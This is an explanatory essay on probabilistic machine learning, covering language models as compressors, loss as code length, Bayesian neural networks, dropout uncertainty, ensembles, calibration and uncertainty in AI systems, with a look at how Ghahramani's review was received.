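A language model can propose sensible learning rates from the first trial because its training text discusses them, whereas a Gaussian process starts each problem with no information about what the inputs mean. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares language-model agents with classical methods on tuning a small language model with a fixed amount of computing. When all methods searched the same list of settings, the classical methods CMA-ES and TPE consistently beat the agents. Letting an agent edit the training code directly narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents had trouble tracking the state of the search across trials, though newer models may have less trouble with this.

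This bears on Gaussian processes only indirectly. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell curve and reshapes the curve around the successful ones. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation, but it models where good and bad settings lie rather than the function itself. In the 2020 contest, packages that used Gaussian processes did better than the one that used TPE. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), CMA-ES also slightly outperformed a language model on average for continuous settings, because it found unusual combinations that the language model would not propose.

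The best method in the first comparison was Centaur, a hybrid that gives a language model access to the internal state of CMA-ES. Centaur beat every purely classical and purely language-based method with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters. Other designs combine language models with Bayesian optimisation. *SemanticOpt* (2025) trains a language model on records of Bayesian optimisation runs. In a test in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a Gaussian process selects each trial, while a language model chooses the kernel and the acquisition function, much as Snoek and colleagues did by hand.

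### From probabilities to bits

Lossless compression stores data in fewer bits in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly. A good code gives short codewords to likely symbols, and the ideal length for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits. Suppose a file contains four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have the ideal lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average is

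1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

A code that treated the symbols as equally likely would need 2 bits for each. Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can have an average length below a limit he called the entropy of the distribution. A wrong model increases the average length. Assigning the four codewords in reverse order, for example, would raise it to 2.625 bits, which is more than the 2 bits needed without a model.

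Better prediction gives better compression, and Ghahramani calls the two problems "two sides of the same coin". Even an ordinary tool such as gzip amounts to a crude probabilistic model of sequences. He counts the Sequence Memoizer and PPM-DP among the best compressors of 2015 and notes that both are equivalent to Bayesian nonparametric models, but gives no compression figures for either.

Both algorithms predict the next symbol from what followed the same recent symbols earlier in the file. Long contexts, such as the last ten letters, are more informative than short ones but occur less often. The Sequence Memoizer uses contexts of every length and pulls the estimate for each context towards the estimate for the next shorter one. This is the same shrinkage that pulls the estimate for a patient with two readings towards the population average. PPM-DP blends long and short contexts in a similar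 way and adjusts the blend as it works through the file.

In a simplified version, suppose the letter q has appeared three times, always followed by u, and that u makes up 3% of all letters. If the overall frequency counts as one extra observation, the probability of u after q is (3 + 0.03) / 4, or 0.76. Encoding the u then takes 0.4 bits, compared with 5.1 without the context. The model is nonparametric because the number of contexts grows with the file. The receiver needs no copy of the model, because it can build the same one from the part of the file it has already decoded.

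### When the model is bigger than the file

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every possibility. With only these probabilities, an arithmetic coder can compress text to within a couple of bits of the ideal total. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested this on the Qwen3 family of open language models, using an approach that Delétang and colleagues had used in 2023. One test file was 1 MB of news articles published a year after the models, so that the models could not have memorised it.

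The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.03 for gzip and 2.47 for zstd, a more modern tool. A model with 14 billion parameters needed 0.60. The smallest model needed 2.11 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, whose language is largely invented, so the advantage depends heavily on how closely a file resembles the training data.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode the file. If the decoder's size didn't count, anyone could "compress" a book to nothing by hiding it there. At one byte per parameter, the small model takes up 600 MB, so Greene puts the total for the 1 MB file at about 4,801 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed text. If larger collections compress at the same rate, the weights add fewer bits per byte, as follows.

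| Amount of news text | zstd | 600 million parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 2.47 | 4,801 | 112,001 |
| 100 GB | 2.47 | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| 1 TB | 2.47 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The small model overtakes zstd at about 2.9 GB. The large model needs roughly 530 GB before its better predictions save more bits than its extra weights add. This is another form of Ockham's razor, in which a complex model has to save more bits than it takes to describe. The model's size counts only once, however, and two people who already have the same model can ignore it, just as people ignore the size of gzip.

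The other drawback is speed. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Waiting to Decompress*, complain that recent papers on compression with language models leave out running times, which are painfully long. The network has to make a full prediction for every token, both when compressing the text and when recovering it. A smaller file saves money only if it reduces storage or transmission costs by more than the computation costs.

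### Training loss as a code length

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, adjusts the network to make the next token in a huge body of text as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the network gives each token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the average number of bits an ideal code would need for each token.

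Greene describes a method called prequential coding, which spares the sender from transmitting the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the current weights, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way before moving on to the next. The total message length is the sum of the losses along the way, plus the length of a short program. A large network is still penalized, because its early predictions are poor and the loss on each one adds to the total.

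The marginal likelihood measures the same thing for a Bayesian model. In the earlier coin example, the sequence with five heads takes 10 bits under the fair-coin model and 11.4 bits under the flexible one, which needs the extra 1.4 bits because it learns the coin's bias from scratch. With nine heads, the flexible model needs only 6.8 bits because learning the bias now improves its predictions enough to shorten the code. Averaging over the parameters gives the same total as predicting each toss in turn and updating after it, so the marginal likelihood already includes the extra bits needed for learning.

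In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists results including a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

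Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures use natural logarithms. Dividing them by 0.693 gives 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. The compressed code would shrink by about 23% from GPT-3.5 to the later model, not counting the size of the models. Cotra and colleagues calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

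*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, questions the comparison because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and its figures may not correct for this. A file of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 1.00 each compresses to the same size as the same file divided into 900 longer tokens with a loss of 1.11 each, but the second loss looks worse. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid the problem. The sample of code was also small.

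Compression also leaves out much of what makes these systems useful. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but its loss was little different. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

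### Who delivered the gains?

Ghahramani predicted that "future advances in compression will come with advances in probabilistic machine learning". Some version of this is almost certain to come true because, by Shannon's theorem, any better compressor is also a better probabilistic model. His suggestion that Bayesian methods, particularly nonparametric ones, would lead these advances was riskier.

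The compressors that do so well on news text are ordinary neural networks. They predict with probabilities, but each learns a single set of weights rather than a probability distribution over weights. Greene compared them with gzip and zstd, which are built for speed, so the gap between language models and the best nonparametric compressors is probably smaller than the one he measured. The Sequence Memoizer also has an advantage on a single small file, because it learns from the file alone and has no weights to send.

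Much of the recent progress in language models came from better data rather than better learning methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with every combination of yearly public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured performance with simple question-answering tests because losses are not comparable when the training texts differ. The split may be different at the largest laboratories.

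## How was the review received, and did neural networks bear out its claim?

The neural networks that compress text so well do not account for uncertainty about their weights. Ghahramani had noted this limitation of deep networks in 2015, and within weeks of the review his group published a way to address it.

### What do people cite the review for?

Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) counts 1,287 citations of the review as of 1 February 2024. Only two of the 35 works by Ghahramani in the index have more: a 1999 introduction to variational methods, with 1,889, and a 2000 article on how the brain controls movement, with 1,709. The figures are rough, because the index leaves out his paper on dropout, discussed below, and counts 29 separate citations of Ghahramani from a single 2017 discussion in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about building machines that learn and think like people.

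The other works that cited the review up to 2019 cover materials design, genomic prediction, tidal currents, neurosurgery and the flickering of distant galaxies. Some titles name a method from the review, such as Gaussian processes or Bayesian optimisation. One work, on detecting disease with deep networks, shares the review's general topic of uncertainty. Another describes a paper-based test for blood groups and has no obvious connection to the review. Titles alone cannot show why a work cited the review, and a citation does not show that the review changed the work.

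The reason for citing the review is clear in one case. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) cites it in a single clause on the importance of representing model uncertainty in fields such as physics and biology. The citation supports the general case for uncertainty rather than any particular method. Since Ghahramani wrote the review and co-wrote the paper, this is weak evidence of how other people received the review.

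### Probabilities that leave something out

A network that classifies images usually ends with a step called softmax, which turns a score for each class into a probability. With two classes, the probability of the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the first class's score minus the second's. This is a real probability, but it is the probability of the label given one particular setting of the weights. It can express that some images are ambiguous. It cannot express that the training data would have allowed quite different weights.

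Suppose five settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and for an unusual image they give s the values 14, 10, 6, 2 and −2. Ordinary training finds only one setting. If it finds the one that gives 6, the network outputs a probability of 99.8%. Averaging the five probabilities, as Ghahramani's theory requires, gives 80%. For an image like those in the training data, the five settings would give nearly the same value of s, so averaging would change little.

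Gal and Ghahramani warn that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. Rudner and Toner (2024) add in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that a network reading handwritten zip codes must divide 100% probability among the ten digits even when the image shows a bug squashed on the envelope, because it can't answer "none of the above". Including that option would not help much, since nobody can collect training examples of everything that isn't a digit.

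### Leaving dropout on

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and passed the same input through the network many times, with different units missing each time. For a network that predicts a number, they estimated

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

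variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

Here ŷₜ is the output of pass t, T is the number of passes and 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. If five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8, and the noise variance is 0.02, the prediction is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the passes give 5, −1, 2, 8 and −4, the prediction is still 2.0, but the standard deviation is 4.2.

They justify this by proving that ordinary dropout training, with the usual penalty on large weights, amounts to a variational method. Training searches among distributions that randomly switch units off for the one closest to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes. Anyone who had already trained a network with dropout could therefore get an uncertainty estimate without retraining. As with any variational method, the closest match can still be poor.

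They compared dropout with two earlier methods for Bayesian neural networks on ten regression datasets, which ranged from 308 to 515,345 examples. Dropout gave the true outcomes the highest probability on all ten and had or tied for the lowest error on nine. Some margins were small. On Boston house prices, dropout's error was 2.97 and the better earlier method's was 3.01, with a standard error of nearly 0.2 on each. The same network without dropout had an error of 3.07 and typically gave the true prices about 12% less probability density.

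In another test, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of a handwritten 1 through twelve positions. The network labelled it 1 in the first five, 5 in the next two and 7 in the rest. Around the change in label, the probabilities from 100 passes through the network could span almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass might have assigned a very high probability to 5. They suggest that a system could hand such cases to a person.

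They also extended the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide series beyond its last measurement. None of their models continued the yearly cycle that the Automatic Statistician had found. With dropout left on, the error bars grew wider farther from the data in a network with one common activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), but stayed bounded in a network with another. Choosing an activation function for fast training therefore also affects how wide the error bars are on unfamiliar inputs.

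### Ordinary networks, averaged

Uncertainty estimates are most useful when inputs are unfamiliar. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested these estimates on a large scale. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They ran similar tests on newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertising records.

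One of their measures was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group has a gap of 0.10 and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Predictions can have a low error and still be uninformative. For example, a forecaster who gives every patient the population's average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help doctors identify who is ill.

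The method they tested that needed the least computation was temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. Halving a score difference of 4, for example, lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. This worked well on data like the training data but much less well as the distortion increased, because the constant is the same for every input, including unfamiliar ones. On the advertising data with altered categories, the predicted probabilities were worse with temperature scaling than without it.

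Ensembles did best on most of the tests. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Ensembles of up to 50 networks helped further, but five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better on the more distorted images, so size alone does not explain the result. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the data shifted.

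The more explicitly Bayesian methods had mixed results. A variational network was the most robust on shifted images of digits, though it was the least accurate on normal ones. It was hard to train on larger problems, and it did so badly on the advertising data that the team left it out of that comparison. Dropout was usually better than temperature scaling, and it beat the ensemble on one measure on the most heavily altered advertising data.

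Ovadia and colleagues classify ensembles as non-Bayesian because nobody chooses a prior over the weights or computes a posterior, and each network's prediction counts equally. But an ensemble's prediction is an average over several settings of the weights, much like an approximation of the integral in Ghahramani's theory with only a few terms. The tests are good evidence that averaging over parameters helps, but much weaker evidence that the average has to follow Bayes' rule.

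### Would a more exact posterior be better?

If the trouble with Bayesian networks is only that the approximations are crude, more accurate computation should fix it. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports evidence against this. Careful Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling from the posterior gave systematically worse predictions than simpler methods, including a single network with ordinary training. The predictions improved significantly when the researchers sharpened the posterior by lowering a "temperature" T:

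p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ) / T)

U(θ) is minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so T = 1 gives the true posterior. Suppose the odds of one setting of the weights over another are 3 to 1 under the true posterior. At T = 0.1 they become 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, as if the same evidence had been observed ten times. As T falls further, the average approaches a single best setting, which is roughly the goal of ordinary training.

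Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomials needed the opposite repair, a posterior that responded less strongly to the data. A Bayesian can reply that both cases involve a wrong model. It is hard to say what a bell-curve prior over millions of weights implies about the functions a network will compute. The likelihood is also questionable, because developers often train image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, and the usual formula does not specify how much evidence a copy adds. This reply defends the theory, but it gives practitioners little reason to spend computation on a more exact posterior until somebody finds a better prior or likelihood. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) took up the question again, so the 2020 result should not be taken as final.

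According to the same 2020 paper, no company had publicly described using a Bayesian neural network in practice. Size is a large part of the difficulty. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) illustrates this with CovidSim, an epidemic simulation with 940 parameters that influenced Britain's decision to lock down in 2020. Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and their colleagues picked 60 parameters to study, found that 19 of them dominated the predictions, and ran the simulation thousands of times with different plausible values. In one scenario, the average number of deaths was almost double the figure in the influential report. That figure came from a single run using one best guess for the parameters, which also hid the uncertainty in the forecast.

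The team could shorten the list of parameters because each one stood for something, such as the delay before a person with symptoms isolates. The weights in a neural network have no such meaning, and a large network has billions of them. In October 2026 Coveney and Edeling published a method that estimates how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions, without first working out which weights matter most. Highfield calls this a step forward but cautions that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

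### Confidence in language models

Language models add a difficulty of their own because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Rudner and Toner give the example of asking for the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct. If a model gives these answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, the total probability for Paris is 99%, even though no single wording has more than 50%. The probabilities that make a language model a good compressor are probabilities of wordings, so calculating the probability of a fact requires adding up the probabilities of all the sentences that state it.

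One way to approximate that sum is to ask the question many times and count how often each answer comes up. This would have caught an early ChatGPT error described by Rudner and Toner, in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish and then went back to the falcon. It would not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. A model can also write that it is 90% sure, but that figure is also generated text, and the only way to tell whether such figures are reliable is to check many of them against the facts.

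A model can be well calibrated without updating its beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In Ghahramani's example of the rare disease, a patient with the symptom has a 0.088% chance of being ill, and finding the genetic marker as well raises this to 6%. A system that gave 0.088% to everybody with the symptom would be perfectly calibrated across those patients while ignoring the marker. Testing for correct updating means giving the system the findings one at a time and checking that each changes the odds by the right factor and that their order does not affect the final answer.

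### Systems that know what they don't know

AI safety researchers study why AI systems behave in unintended ways and how to prevent it. Ovadia and colleagues had already cited a 2016 research agenda from this field, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as a reason to test networks on shifted data. By 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had devoted an instalment of its AI safety series to uncertainty. Rudner and Toner, who wrote it, describe the aim as building systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot might show a confidence score beside each answer, or a self-driving car might sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle.

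Rudner and Toner worry mainly that conditions will change between training and use. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco has probably never encountered snow and may fail in a Boston winter. Engineers who expect snow can prepare for it, but they cannot test a system on situations nobody has thought of. Rudner and Toner conclude that there may never be a system that recognises its own limits with complete certainty. They also warn that displaying a confidence score can itself create false confidence.

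They treat Bayesian inference as one of four approaches. It is attractive because exact inference would be mathematically guaranteed to represent the model's uncertainty accurately. But exact inference is impossible for a modern network, and any approximation loses that guarantee.

Conformal prediction works with any model, and its guarantee holds in practice. Suppose a forecaster has predicted the temperature on 99 past days not used in training. The forecaster sorts the 99 errors by size, takes the 95th smallest, say 3 degrees, and adds a margin of that size on either side of the next forecast. If the forecast is 85°F, the range is 82°F to 88°F, and at least 95% of ranges made this way will contain the true temperature. The method needs no prior and little computing. But the guarantee assumes that future days resemble past ones, so it fails under the kind of change that makes uncertainty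 estimates most valuable.

Another option is to train the network to give uncertain answers on a second dataset, chosen to differ from the first. This works well when the unusual inputs it later receives resemble that second dataset, but isn't guaranteed to work otherwise. Ensembles don't need a second dataset and often give good estimates, but their networks may all give the same wrong answer. Training five copies of a very large language model would also take about five times as much computation as training one.

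The case for Bayesian methods in large models therefore mostly concerns unfamiliar situations, where the alternatives that need less computation are weakest. A model trained on much more data should meet fewer such situations, but the extra training data does not help a user recognise those that remain, or provide more information about a patient with only two test results. However, the tests by Ovadia and colleagues give no reason to expect an approximate posterior to beat a small ensemble on unfamiliar data.

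Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, object to the shared assumption that users need a number. Their examples include a doctor considering whether to document possible domestic abuse and a teacher judging whether material is culturally sensitive. They propose that professional communities work out together how AI systems should communicate these kinds of uncertainty. The objection carries some weight because it comes partly from inside the field. Neil Lawrence helped invent the deep Gaussian process, on which Gal and Ghahramani built their theory of dropout.

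A Bayesian could still give a probability that the abuse took place. But the doctor also has to decide whether recording it is appropriate, and no later event will show whether that decision was right, so a stated 70% probability that it is appropriate cannot be checked. This objection counts against treating probability as a complete way to express doubt, but it does not affect Ghahramani's main examples, such as diagnosis and forecasting, where the truth usually becomes known.

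### Ghahramani's later views

In the *Strachey Lecture* at the University of Oxford, Ghahramani (2017) called the results of deep learning spectacular, but said that neural networks need a great deal of data and computing, are hard to optimise and interpret, and represent uncertainty poorly. He was then helping to run Uber's AI laboratory, and he used a self-driving car as his example. If the system gives a probability of 0.1 that a pedestrian is ahead, he wanted a pedestrian to be there 10% of the time, so that the car could act on the estimate.

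Ghahramani did not present probabilistic modelling as a rival to neural networks. He pointed out that most networks learn by maximising a likelihood, which makes them statistical models, and that researchers can put a prior on their weights. He told the Oxford audience that his real motivation was automation, not a love of probabilities. He ended by saying that the probabilistic framework isn't the only way to do machine learning but is "a really useful organising principle". That claim is easier to defend than the review's prediction that the framework would play a central role in ever more powerful AI, because an organising principle can be useful even if most successful systems never compute a posterior.

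By 2026 Ghahramani was a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a professor at Cambridge. That August the company released *The mathematics of AI uncertainty*, a podcast episode about his work. In the episode description, the company says that today's AI seems to lack self-doubt and usually answers with "unwavering authority", even when it is wrong. It asks, without answering, whether better handling of uncertainty will be one of the missing pieces in improving AI.
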